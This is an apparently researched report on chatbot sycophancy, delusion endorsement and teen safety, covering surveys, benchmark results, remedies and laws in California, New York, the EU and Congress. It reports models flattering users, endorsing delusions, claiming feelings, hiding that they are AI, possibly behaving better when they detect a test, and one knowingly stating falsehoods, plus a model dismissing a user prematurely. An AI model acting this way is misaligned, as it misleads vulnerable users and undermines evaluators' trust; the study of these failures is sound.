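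It is also hard to tell whether chatbots have since improved. Meta told Education Week that the November test predated updates to make its AI safer for teenagers, but only repeating the test could show whether those updates worked. Newser's *Chatbots Thought They Were Teens, Encouraged Violence* (2026) describes a newer test by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, in which eight of ten major AI platforms gave apparent teenagers detailed advice on targets and weapons more than half the time. The result is discouraging, but the questions were about planning attacks, so it does not show whether chatbots now flatter minors less, claim less often to be real or handle distress better.

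Character.AI has been phasing out open-ended chats for under-18s, so anyone repeating the ParentsTogether test would first have to find out whether a child can still access them by giving a false age. In August 2025 the company was not checking ages at all.

### Why flattery might affect teenagers more

Radesky and other specialists argue that agreeable chatbots are especially risky for teenagers because of their stage of development. In ConnectSafely's *AI Chatbots & Teen Social Emotional Skills*, the psychologist Tianjun Sun says adolescents are still developing core emotional and social skills, which chatbots are not inherently designed to support. The argument is plausible, but much of it rests on research on friends and social media rather than chatbots.

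Teenagers tend to care a great deal about what others think of them, so a chatbot's praise might affect them more than it affects adults. The best evidence for this sensitivity comes from studies of peer influence. In driving-game experiments, teenagers took more risks when friends were watching, while adults drove much the same either way. Approval from software may not have the same effect, especially if a teenager knows that it praises everybody.

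Surveys provide a little direct evidence about trust. Robb and Mann found that 27 per cent of 13- and 14-year-olds trusted companions' advice quite a bit or completely, compared with 20 per cent of 15- to 17-year-olds. In the 2026 survey, 42 per cent of children believed that AI can tell true things from false ones. Common Sense Media marked this answer as wrong, which is debatable now that models can often spot false claims. But a child who fully believes that AI can do this may treat its compliments as expert judgements.

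Teenagers are also working out who they are. They try on beliefs and roles, and other people's mixed reactions help them decide which to keep. If a 14-year-old wonders whether he is a mathematical genius, a teacher might give him a harder problem, while a sycophantic chatbot might simply agree. The staged tests show that chatbots can be this agreeable. When Connor, an invented 15-year-old, said that women make up accusations of assault for money, a character based on Joe Rogan called it a "real problem". Because Connor was invented, the effect on a real teenager's identity remains an inference.

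Young people's weaker impulse control could make it harder for them to stop using a chatbot, or easier to act on bad advice. The survey evidence is mixed. A fifth of young AI users told Common Sense Media that a month without AI would be hard, as did 42 per cent of those who used it daily. But signs of dependence were more common at 16 and 17 than at 9 to 12 (36 against 25 per cent), which is not what one would expect if immaturity were the main cause. Older teenagers use AI more, and one of the three questions behind these figures was about homework, so the comparison is inconclusive. The adults who tested Character.AI also felt a pull to continue for longer than they had intended.

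Radesky argues that friction with other people teaches teenagers when they have crossed a line, how to adapt and how to make up after an argument. An AI companion that is always available and always on their side could replace this practice in handling disagreement. This has not yet happened to most teenagers. In Robb and Mann's survey, 80 per cent of companion users spent more time with friends than with companions, and only 6 per cent spent less. Thirty-nine per cent said they had used social skills in real life that they had practised with companions, and 11 per cent had used what they practised to apologise or resolve conflicts.

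Those answers are encouraging but hard to interpret. A teenager who rehearses an apology with a flattering chatbot may not learn how the other person will take it. Ibrahim and colleagues found slightly lower social satisfaction among adults who used a sycophantic chatbot, but it is not known whether teenagers would react more strongly.

### Loneliness, mood and possible benefits

Children who use AI more tend to be lonelier. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54 per cent of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 per cent of those who used AI less than once a month or never. Daily users were also slightly less happy, rating their happiness at 7.9 out of 10 on average, against 8.5 for children who never used AI. More than 80 per cent of daily users rated their happiness at 7 or higher.

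Lonely children may be more interested in AI. Suppose that 450 of 1,000 children are lonely and that AI has no effect on loneliness. If 30 per cent of the lonely children and 20 per cent of the others use AI every day, there will be 135 lonely daily users and 110 others. Lonely children will make up 55 per cent of daily users, almost exactly the share in the survey.

Other answers support this explanation. Among AI users who found it hard to make friends, 48 per cent had discussed their feelings or problems with AI, against 31 per cent of those who made friends easily. McBain and colleagues found that people aged 12 to 21 who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health were more likely than others to have asked a chatbot for advice about it. Some distressed teenagers are therefore probably seeking help wherever they can find it. But a lonely child could also turn to a chatbot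 that then makes the loneliness worse.

In the November 2025 survey, 91.7 per cent of young people who had asked chatbots for mental health advice found it at least somewhat helpful. McBain and colleagues caution that these ratings may reflect sycophancy rather than good advice. A clearer benefit is that chatbots sometimes direct children to other help. Among lonely children who had discussed their feelings with AI, 48 per cent said a chatbot had told them where to find mental health support. But McBain and colleagues found that 63.3 per cent of the young people who asked chatbots for mental health advice had told nobody, so a parent or doctor would often have no chance to correct a bad answer.

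These surveys questioned each group only once, so they cannot show whether heavy use or loneliness comes first. To learn that, researchers have to follow the same teenagers over time. Common Sense Media plans to repeat its survey with new groups of children, which will show how use is changing but not how individual children change.

### Testing flattery on real minors

None of these surveys or staged tests measured how flattery affects real minors, and none tested what happens when a chatbot tells a child that they are chosen or uniquely gifted. The experiments on adults make it reasonable to worry about teenagers but cannot show how large the effect on them would be.

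Experiments with minors are possible, but they face stricter limits. Parents normally have to consent and the child has to agree. McBain and colleagues needed both even to ask minors questions. Ethics boards generally allow only small risks in studies that offer the children no direct benefit, so researchers could not spend weeks convincing a 13-year-old that she has a cosmic mission. Explaining the deception afterwards might not undo it, since a child who firmly believes in the mission can treat the explanation as part of a plot.

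An experiment could instead reduce the flattery that teenagers already receive. Researchers could recruit teenagers who already use a chatbot and randomly give half of them a version that validates users less. The other half would keep the usual version, so the study would not expose anyone to extra flattery. Researchers could compare the two groups' loneliness, sleep and quarrels with friends over several months, and step in if a conversation became dangerous. Chatbot companies are well placed to run such a trial because they already run A/B tests. The trial would probably include too few extreme cases to measure the effect of claims of special status. Researchers could study that effect in chat logs that teenagers and their parents choose to share.

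## Whether newer models flatter and endorse delusions less

Most of the conversations described so far were with GPT-4o or other models that companies have since replaced. Tests published in 2026 show that OpenAI's newer models endorse delusions much less often than GPT-4o did. But some models released by other companies around the same time did about as badly as GPT-4o, or worse. Long conversations also still make even improved models less safe.

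### Replaying real conversations

*DelusionEval*, published in August 2026, tests models on the conversations of people who reported harm. The researchers took 589 stretches of up to 20 messages from 18 of the people in the chat-log study. For each user message, the model under test read the real conversation up to that point and wrote the next reply, without seeing its own earlier replies. GPT-5.1 judged whether each reply showed one of 16 behaviours.

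Four of the behaviours form a group labelled "delusional". GPT-4o showed behaviour from this group in 50.3 per cent of its replies, and GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, did so in 15.6 per cent. Much of this behaviour in GPT-5.4 is mild, because the group includes any talk of metaphysical themes such as awakening. GPT-5.4 endorsed a delusion in only 1.2 per cent of replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.20 |
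|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises or encourages the user | 88.6% | 61.7% | 73.8% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Ascribes grand significance | 45.1% | 6.7% | 22.3% | 33.3% | 49.1% |
| Endorses a delusion | 36.7% | 1.2% | 12.3% | 32.1% | 62.3% |
| Claims or implies sentience | 45.4% | 13.9% | 27.3% | 50.2% | 66.2% |
| Expresses romantic interest | 50.0% | 21.1% | 31.1% | 59.2% | 71.9% |
| Discourages self-harm | 30.0% | 70.0% | 47.4% | 37.4% | 37.4% |

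(Scores from spring 2026. Each row covers the histories chosen for that behaviour, so the figures don't show how common it is in ordinary use.)

GPT-5.4 ascribed grand significance about a seventh as often as GPT-4o, but Grok 4.20, made by Elon Musk's xAI, did so slightly more often than GPT-4o, so newer models are not always better. OpenAI's models did not improve steadily either, since GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, had a delusional score of 32.3 per cent.

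Larger models did not reliably do better either. The medium-sized GPT-5.4 mini scored 11.2 per cent on the delusional group, lower than both the full model and the smallest version. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the much smaller Flash-Lite. The small Qwen3.5-9B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the lowest sycophancy score of all, 9.9 per cent, but it discouraged harm in only 5.0 per cent of replies, the worst result in the test.

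Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason before replying lowered its delusional score by 2.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The written reasoning of a larger Qwen model suggests why thinking longer may not help. The reasoning included a statement that the model should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but it also classed the conversation as role-play, and the model then told the user that this was the mission it was born for.

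### Selected histories and automated judges

GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies in these histories, and 86.2 per cent of the originals showed delusional behaviour. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same histories, the figure was 50.3 per cent. They had picked the histories because something bad had happened in them, so a second attempt would usually look better than the first. ChatGPT's system prompt and memory, which the test leaves out, may also have made the originals worse. Comparing GPT-5.4 with the originals would therefore exaggerate progress, and the rerun is the fair baseline.

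The histories also put newer models in situations they might never have created. By the time GPT-5.4 replies, GPT-4o may already have told the user that she is a prophet. The test mostly measures whether a model can recover from such a start, which Mehta and colleagues had called for. It doesn't measure how often the model would begin a spiral, or whether it would build on its own mistakes.

The judge, GPT-5.1, is another weak point. It agreed with the human majority on 79.8 per cent of the messages that people had also labelled, but some of that agreement would be expected by chance (kappa was 0.51). It also comes from OpenAI, which made the best-scoring models, and could be lenient towards a style like its own, although OpenAI's GPT-4o scored badly. Ordinary labelling errors could not easily explain the gap between 36.7 and 1.2 per cent, but they could explain a difference of a few points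 between two models.

A model might also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. The researchers replaced real names with invented full names, some with professional titles, which can look odd in a casual chat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures in alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable, partly because models may know they are being evaluated.

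### Why one question is not enough

The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 more of the conversation that preceded each stretch. GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0 per cent of replies in the relevant histories without these earlier messages, and in 41.1 per cent with 350 of them. The two figures don't cover exactly the same conversations, because many had fewer than 350 earlier messages. They also count every reply in a history, including some to messages that may not have mentioned suicide.

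A statistical analysis in *DelusionEval* separated the effect of the history's length from the effect of how often the chatbot had already shown the same behaviour. Each additional 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and romantic or friendly attachment by about 6, and lowered discouragement of harm by about 4. Length had no clear effect on sycophancy, so a test that measures only praise could miss these changes.

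Tests that Anthropic published in December 2025 showed a large improvement between two Claude models in longer conversations, but very little on single messages. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to single messages about suicide or self-harm 97.2 per cent of the time, and the newer Opus 4.5 did so 98.6 per cent of the time. In longer conversations, the rates were 56 per cent for Opus 4.1 and 86 per cent for Opus 4.5.

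Even if a model is no more likely to fail later in a conversation, rare failures add up. Suppose a model endorses a delusion in one reply out of 100, and each reply is independent of the others. It will pass a single-question test 99 per cent of the time, but its chance of getting through 100 replies without a failure is only about 37 per cent (0.99^100). In a real conversation, one failure can also make the next more likely.

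### Simulated users

Real logs are scarce and hard to anonymise, so many researchers have a second language model play the user. Spiral-Bench, created by Sam Paech in 2025, scores simulated conversations on nine kinds of behaviour, and *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) uses simulated users to measure whether models confirm delusions and enable harm. Both found the problem widespread in that year's models. Unlike a replayed log, a simulated user can respond to what the tested model says, but it may not act like a real person.

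In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) used simulation to separate delusion from distress. They invented 30 users based on reported cases and had each hold 16-turn conversations in two versions. In both versions, the user became more distressed and finally mentioned self-harm or harming others. In one, the user also held a delusion, such as that the AI was a god.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5 per cent of replies. Llama-3.3-70B, an older model that anyone can download, did so in 41 per cent, and three smaller downloadable models in 53 to 61 per cent. Some models also offered help less often when the user expressed a delusion. In the final, most dangerous phase, OLMo-3-7B pointed the user towards help at least once in 66 per cent of conversations without a delusion, but only 22 per cent of those with one. When asked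 to rate the user's distress, the models detected it about equally well in both kinds of conversation, so the failure was in how they responded to it.

### Thirty days with the same script

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in November and December 2025 by sending each the same 30 messages, one a day. The messages come from an imaginary user who starts out stressed and asks about online privacy. Over the month he sleeps badly, withdraws, and comes to suspect that hidden forces are influencing him and the people around him. Four psychology students rated each reply for whether it treated the messages as possible signs of illness.

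The researchers describe four patterns:

- Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the user as unwell from day 3 and told him to stop talking to the chatbot, which they consider premature.
- The two versions of GPT-5.1 recognised a problem on days 7 and 14 but never advised him to step away from the chatbot. They offered themselves as helpers instead.
- GPT-4o and several older Claude models recognised it only in the fourth week or so, and some of them wavered afterwards.
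- Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4 never settled on a clinical view and became more deeply involved in the user's suspicions.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had two of the better results and fit none of these patterns. They identified the problem on days 5 and 6, and soon advised the user to take a break from the chatbot. Opus 4.5 remained supportive while doing so, although the raters often disagreed about how supportive a reply was.

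The script shows when a model starts responding differently, which a single score would hide. But each model had only one conversation, and the user never reacted to the model's replies. If a model urged him on day 7 to see a doctor, he would still send the next suspicious message on day 8. A real user might have gone to the doctor, or found a more agreeable chatbot.

### Models released in autumn 2026

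Most of the models in these tests now have successors. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models, including four from September 2026. They used 969 opening messages based on real ChatGPT conversations and had language models rewrite two thirds of these messages. They then checked whether the replies broke rules, such as those against flattering users, going along with questionable claims, hiding that the chatbot is an AI and posing as a replacement for human company.

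| Model | Release | Share of checks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | Early 2025 | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 27.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 28.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 19.2% |
| Grok-4.7 | September 2026 | 13.8% |

xAI went from the worst result to the best in 19 months, while Anthropic's Opus models hardly changed in seven. As in the replay test, extra reasoning made no difference. The researchers had published the opening messages in May, so companies could have trained their September models on them. But Huang and colleagues kept 229 longer conversations private, and Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra also did best on those, failing 20.1 and 24.0 per cent of checks.

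These percentages come from messages chosen because at least one of three older models had answered them badly, so they are much higher than the rates in everyday use. They also cover failures other than flattery. The most common failure for both Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra was hiding that it is an AI, at 53.1 and 58.9 per cent of the relevant checks. A good result here doesn't show that Grok-4.7 has stopped endorsing delusions, which Grok 4.20 did in most of the replayed replies tested for it.

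Companies also test their own models and publish the results in system cards. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in conversations where signs of self-harm emerge gradually and on a test of emotional reliance among under-18s.

Anthropic's results were less encouraging. In June 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm, and said that changes to the system prompt on its own site had largely dealt with this and other problems. Apps built on these models use different system prompts and may not get the same protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models' successors, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, describes mixed safety results. Mythos 5.1 was more likely than recent Claude models to knowingly make a false statement when a system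 prompt called for it and the harm seemed low.

### Remedies and their measured effects

Retraining has produced the largest reported gains. In October 2025 OpenAI compared ChatGPT's default model from August with a version retrained for sensitive conversations. The share of replies that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 27.3 to 92.6 per cent in difficult mental health conversations, and from 50.7 to 97.6 per cent in conversations about emotional reliance. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that its 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 per cent lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. Both companies designed the tests as well as the training, so independent results such as GPT-5.4's are stronger evidence that retraining can work.

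Changing the instructions is easier but less reliable. Aquilina and colleagues tried several approaches on the four downloadable models. Having a model assess the user's distress before replying cut the odds of a reply that enabled harm by 64 per cent when there was no delusion, but by only about 3 per cent when there was one, calculated from the reported odds ratios (0.36 × 2.69 ≈ 0.97). Confirmation of delusions fell significantly only when the model first judged whether the user was delusional and then wrote itself advice on how to respond. That judgement was unreliable, since one model missed 80 per cent of delusional messages.

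Users can also reframe a request, for example by asking for criticism or presenting an idea as someone else's. Asking for truthful answers at the start helped in Sharma and colleagues' test, but Allan Brooks's repeated requests for honesty, made amid a long history of praise, did not. Starting a new conversation with a neutral question may work better than asking for honesty in an existing one.

If long histories make a model worse, limiting its memory should also help. The finding that personal profiles increase sycophancy is consistent with this. Replacing the history with a summary may not be a safe compromise, however. When Aquilina and colleagues had models summarise the conversation before each reply, the models offered help less often, perhaps because the summary repeated the delusion. The models still had the conversation itself, so this did not directly test a memory limit. A memory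 limit would also make a chatbot less useful to people who want it to remember their illness or their work.

OpenAI has added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. A break may help someone sleep or talk to a friend, but if they return to the same conversation, the model receives the same history.

The company also moves sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. The replay test gives some idea of the possible benefit, because it also switches models halfway through a conversation. GPT-5.4 endorsed far fewer delusions than GPT-4o when it took over. The benefit depends on a detector flagging the danger in time. OpenAI has also expanded access to crisis hotlines.

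The most drastic option is to end the conversation, as Claude Opus 4.1 did on the last day of the 30-day script instead of answering the final message. Sterna and colleagues note that Anthropic had introduced this feature to protect the model's welfare rather than the user's. Ending a conversation stops the chatbot from adding to a delusion, but it can also leave someone alone when they most need support. A single case with an imaginary user can't show which effect matters more.

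### The cost of coldness

On day 3 of the script, the user wrote that he had slept badly and kept thinking about being watched through his devices. He asked whether companies could track people closely enough to influence their habits. Companies do track people, and a bad night's sleep is not psychosis, so Claude Haiku 4.5 could have answered the question and asked about his sleep. Telling him to leave and find a professional might make him feel dismissed and less willing to mention his fears again.

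Haiku 4.5 also seemed colder in Aquilina and colleagues' simulated conversations. On a scale from 0 to 2 for dismissing the user's emotions, it scored 0.71 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.38. Human raters agreed poorly on this scale, but two different tests suggest that Haiku 4.5 is colder. GPT-5.5 confirmed delusions about as rarely as Haiku 4.5, so a model does not seem to need to be cold to be safe. Clinicians likewise try to acknowledge that a fear is real to the patient without agreeing that it is true.

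Automatic safeguards can also mistake distress for delusion. One of the small models in that study judged 62 per cent of messages from distressed but non-delusional users to be delusional. If a chatbot acted on such judgements, it would treat most people who wrote to it about a divorce or a bereavement as possibly delusional. Novelists and people who enjoy role-play would have similar problems. Huang and colleagues treat their rules as defaults that an informed adult can override, for instance by asking for a fictional character.

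OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than earlier models, refuses fewer harmless requests and adds fewer judgemental caveats.

A cold chatbot can also drive users away, as the protests over the loss of GPT-4o showed. It would be unfair to assume that all the protesters were addicted to flattery. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who preferred the sycophantic chatbot often said it was the easiest to talk to. A model could be easy to talk to without endorsing delusions, such as a user's belief that they have overturned physics.

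## California's companion chatbot law and other rules

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, has applied since 1 January 2026. It mainly covers disclosure and the handling of suicidal users, and has no rule against flattery. A second California law, signed in September 2026 and named after Adam Raine, restricts the flattery of children from July 2027.

### What SB 243 requires

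SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. A product can therefore qualify even if it isn't marketed as a friend or partner. In *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots. The definition excludes simple voice assistants, video game characters that can talk only about the game, and bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help.

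For all users, a company must:

- disclose that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was
- have a protocol for preventing messages that encourage suicide or self-harm, which includes referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and publish its details
- warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

For users it knows are minors, it must also:

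- tell them they are talking to AI
- remind them at least every three hours of a continuing conversation to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret, because it could rise if more users were in distress, the app had more users or the company got better at detecting distress. The reports will not cover sycophancy or delusions.

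The law gives no agency the job of enforcing it, but anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. A mother is trying to use this right in a suit filed in Los Angeles in early December 2026. According to Barmann (2026), in *Google Sued By Mother After Daughter Gets Lured*, she alleges that a YouTube advertisement led her nine-year-old daughter to PolyBuzz, where a character posing as a classmate sent the girl sexual messages. She is suing Google and PolyBuzz's maker, neither of which had commented.

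The girl had allegedly indicated in an early chat that she was under 13, which could help show that the company knew she was a minor. But SB 243's rule on sexual content covers images and direct statements that a minor should engage in sexual conduct, and the defendants could argue that a written role-play is neither. If the company omitted any of the reminders or disclosures, that might be easier to prove, but the family would then have to connect the omission to the girl's injury.

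### A chatbot that says only it understands you

Suppose a 15-year-old in California uses a general-purpose chatbot for homework and starts telling it about his parents. The chatbot replies that nobody else understands him the way it does.

The chatbot probably counts as a companion chatbot, since it can hold such a conversation and return to it the next day. If the boy gave his real age when he signed up, the company knows he is a minor and has to tell him he is talking to AI. If he claimed to be 19, the duties towards minors may not apply. The three-hour reminder will not appear if he talks for 40 minutes each night. The suicide protocol applies only if he mentions suicide or self-harm, or the chatbot produces such content.

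The reply itself breaks no rule in SB 243. The company could comply fully while its chatbot, labeled as AI, made the same claim every evening.

Adam's Law would treat this reply differently. It requires companies that let children use their chatbots to take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). The table shows how both laws would apply to some invented replies to the boy.

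| Reply | SB 243 | Adam's Law, from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| "Only I understand you" | Allowed | Restricted, as a claim of special understanding based on a unique relationship |
| "Don't tell your mother you've been hurting yourself" | Requires a crisis protocol, but has no rule about telling adults | Restricted, as discouraging a child from sharing safety concerns |
| "I have feelings too" | Allowed, if the company discloses that it is AI | Restricted, as a claim to be capable of emotion |
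| "You have overturned physics" | Allowed | Probably restricted, as flattery disproportionate to the context |
| "Yes, your classmates are secretly watching you" | Allowed | Not on the list |

The omission in the last row is notable because a chatbot can feed a delusional spiral without praising anyone. A company might still have to address such spirals in the risk assessment that the law requires before each major release, because that assessment must cover severe psychological harm. The duty is to take reasonable measures, so a single bad reply would not prove a violation.

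### What else Adam's Law changes

Default settings will limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day on each company's chatbots, and only a parent will be able to change this. A child who reaches the daily limit could still move to another company's app. Character.AI has reported that its active users average two hours a day. The default settings will also turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, with some exceptions for memory from age 16. The tests in which personal profiles and long histories made models more sycophantic or less safe give some support to the memory rule, although they did not involve children.

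Under the text of California's law, when a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, a company can either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It must notify a parent, where practicable, if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. These rules are less strict than Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, which says companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

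Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children and parents can also sue, but they must show actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. A prosecutor could therefore act against a chatbot that flattered thousands of children slightly, even though most of those children could not show enough harm to sue.

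Independent audits begin by 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Character.AI and Chai both earn far less, so the first audits would cover large general-purpose companies and leave out some of the apps most dependent on engagement.

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors on 1 January 2027, but most of the duties replacing them don't start until 1 July. Going by these dates, for the six months in between, neither law will require companies to remind minors to take breaks. *CA SB300*, another bill to amend the same part of SB 243, was awaiting an Assembly committee in July 2026, according to LegiScan.

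### New York, Colorado and Congress

| Law or bill | Main rules | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | AI disclosure, suicide protocol, three-hour reminders for known minors | In force |
| California, Adam's Law | Age checks, time limits, restrictions on flattery and claims of special understanding | Signed; most duties start in July 2027 |
| New York, companion law | AI notices and a suicide protocol for users of all ages | In force since November 2025 |
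| Colorado, chatbot law | Age estimation for any public conversational AI service | Passed in 2026; detailed rules in draft |
| Federal, GUARD Act | Ban on AI companions for minors, disclosure to everyone | Approved by a Senate committee, not law |

New York requires a notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, for both adults and minors. The state attorney general enforces the law, which gives users no specific right to sue. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, while California's law covers systems capable of one. A company could therefore argue that New York's law does not cover its homework assistant.

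These definitions matter because Allan Brooks, Eugene Torres, Micky Small and Adam Raine all used ChatGPT, not a companion app. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to word state safety rules to exempt some of their key products. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) also lists Connecticut's SB 5 among the laws now affecting companion apps.

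The GUARD Act goes furthest. Besides banning companion chatbots for minors, it would create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves or others, according to a press release from Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April, and the bill, formally the *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), went to the full Senate on 11 May.

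Several other bills compete with it. The SAFE KIDS Act, introduced in June, partly responds to children's emotional dependence on chatbots, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes a bill that would stop chatbots from having romantic interactions with children. The House has passed its own package of online safety bills, which several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

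Congress could also weaken the state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws. Whether California's flattery rule survived would depend on the bill's final wording.

### The European bans

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025, and two of the bans could apply to chatbots of any kind:

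- **Manipulative techniques.** An AI system may not use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm.
- **Exploiting vulnerability.** An AI system may not exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation so as to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

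Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Both bans apply if the distortion is either the objective or the effect, so a company cannot escape them just by showing that it meant no harm. The ban on manipulative techniques is harder to apply because it includes the word "purposefully". But in its 2025 guidelines, which do not bind courts, the European Commission accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without its maker intending it, and gives feedback from human raters as one possible route. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated thumbs-up ratings fits this description well.

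Ordinary sycophancy would seldom meet the other conditions. A chatbot that overpraises a poem has not caused significant harm, and the slightly lower social satisfaction in the three-week trial also seems far below the threshold. A chatbot that convinced a user to stop taking psychiatric medication would be a much stronger case, but a regulator would have to show that the chatbot's technique affected the decision. Because the wording includes "reasonably likely", the regulator could rely on tests and earlier incidents instead of waiting for proof that a particular user was harmed.

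The ban on exploiting vulnerability does not contain the word "purposefully". It could cover a chatbot that exploited a 15-year-old's immaturity, or an adult's mental illness if the illness counted as a disability. Loneliness is not on the ban's list of vulnerabilities, so a lonely adult might have to rely on the ban on manipulative techniques. It is also unsettled what "exploits" means when a chatbot flatters everybody equally. If it flatters teenagers no more than adults, a company could say that it exploits nobody's age, although the same flattery may affect teenagers more. That argument would be harder to make if the company had found such an effect in its own tests and released the model anyway.

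### Attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The commission also asked how the companies make money from engagement. It issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so they did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

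In December 2025, 42 attorneys general from US states and territories wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They wanted safety tests before release, independent audits, and direct notice to users exposed to such harmful outputs. The letter was one of the few official documents to treat sycophancy as a safety problem for adults as well as children. It created no legal duties, but a prosecutor could later cite it as evidence that a company had been warned.

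The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 have to rely on older laws. Bernard and Hendrix describe claims that OpenAI encouraged paranoia and delusions, gave its app a misleading age rating of 12 or 13 and up, and collected children's data without proper consent. Counting Florida's suit, nine state courts may consider many of the same questions at once and reach different answers.

Privacy regulators can act too. Mills reports that Italy fined Replika €5 million under European data protection law, partly for inadequate age checks. Italy did not have to show that Replika's messages had harmed anyone.

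### Age limits, age estimation and parental controls

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November and limit their daily chat time until then. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making stories. The company said it would combine its own age estimates with checks by an outside provider. Anthropic requires Claude users to be at least 18, while OpenAI allows people to use ChatGPT from age 13.

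OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent who links their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off its memory and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. In January 2026 the company began estimating users' ages from their behaviour and account details. Adults wrongly treated as minors can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

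Such estimates will mistake many adults for minors, because most users are adults. Suppose 100,000 of a million users are minors, and a system correctly flags 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of the adults. It will flag 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, and miss 10,000 minors. One in three people it flags will be an adult who has to prove their age or accept a version meant for teenagers.

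Adam's Law relies first on an age bracket that phones and other devices will pass to apps. For chatbots used in a web browser, Eichen and Leong expect that companies will have to meet new state rules, and the draft of those rules treats self-declared ages as insufficient. Barmann reports that PolyBuzz's Android app was rated 17 and up, but cites a parenting site's finding that the web version did not ask users their age. PolyBuzz also has a teen mode, which someone has to turn on and which cannot then be turned off.

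### Objections and replies

Privacy advocates worry that protecting children will require everyone to prove their age, often to a company that also stores their intimate conversations. Devices can partly address this by passing on a user's age bracket without a name or birth date. Under Adam's Law, a company can also avoid age checks by giving every user the child protections. But adults would then have the same default time limits until the company knew they were not children, and many would probably rather show an identity document than accept the limits.

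*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report by Ambrose (2026) for a technology policy think tank, calls age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans ineffective ideas borrowed from social media. It recommends transparency, targeted safeguards and parental controls, and warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a confusing patchwork of laws. Business groups made similar complaints about Adam's Law, including its cost to startups, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. OpenAI supported the law, though it can afford compliance more easily than a startup can.

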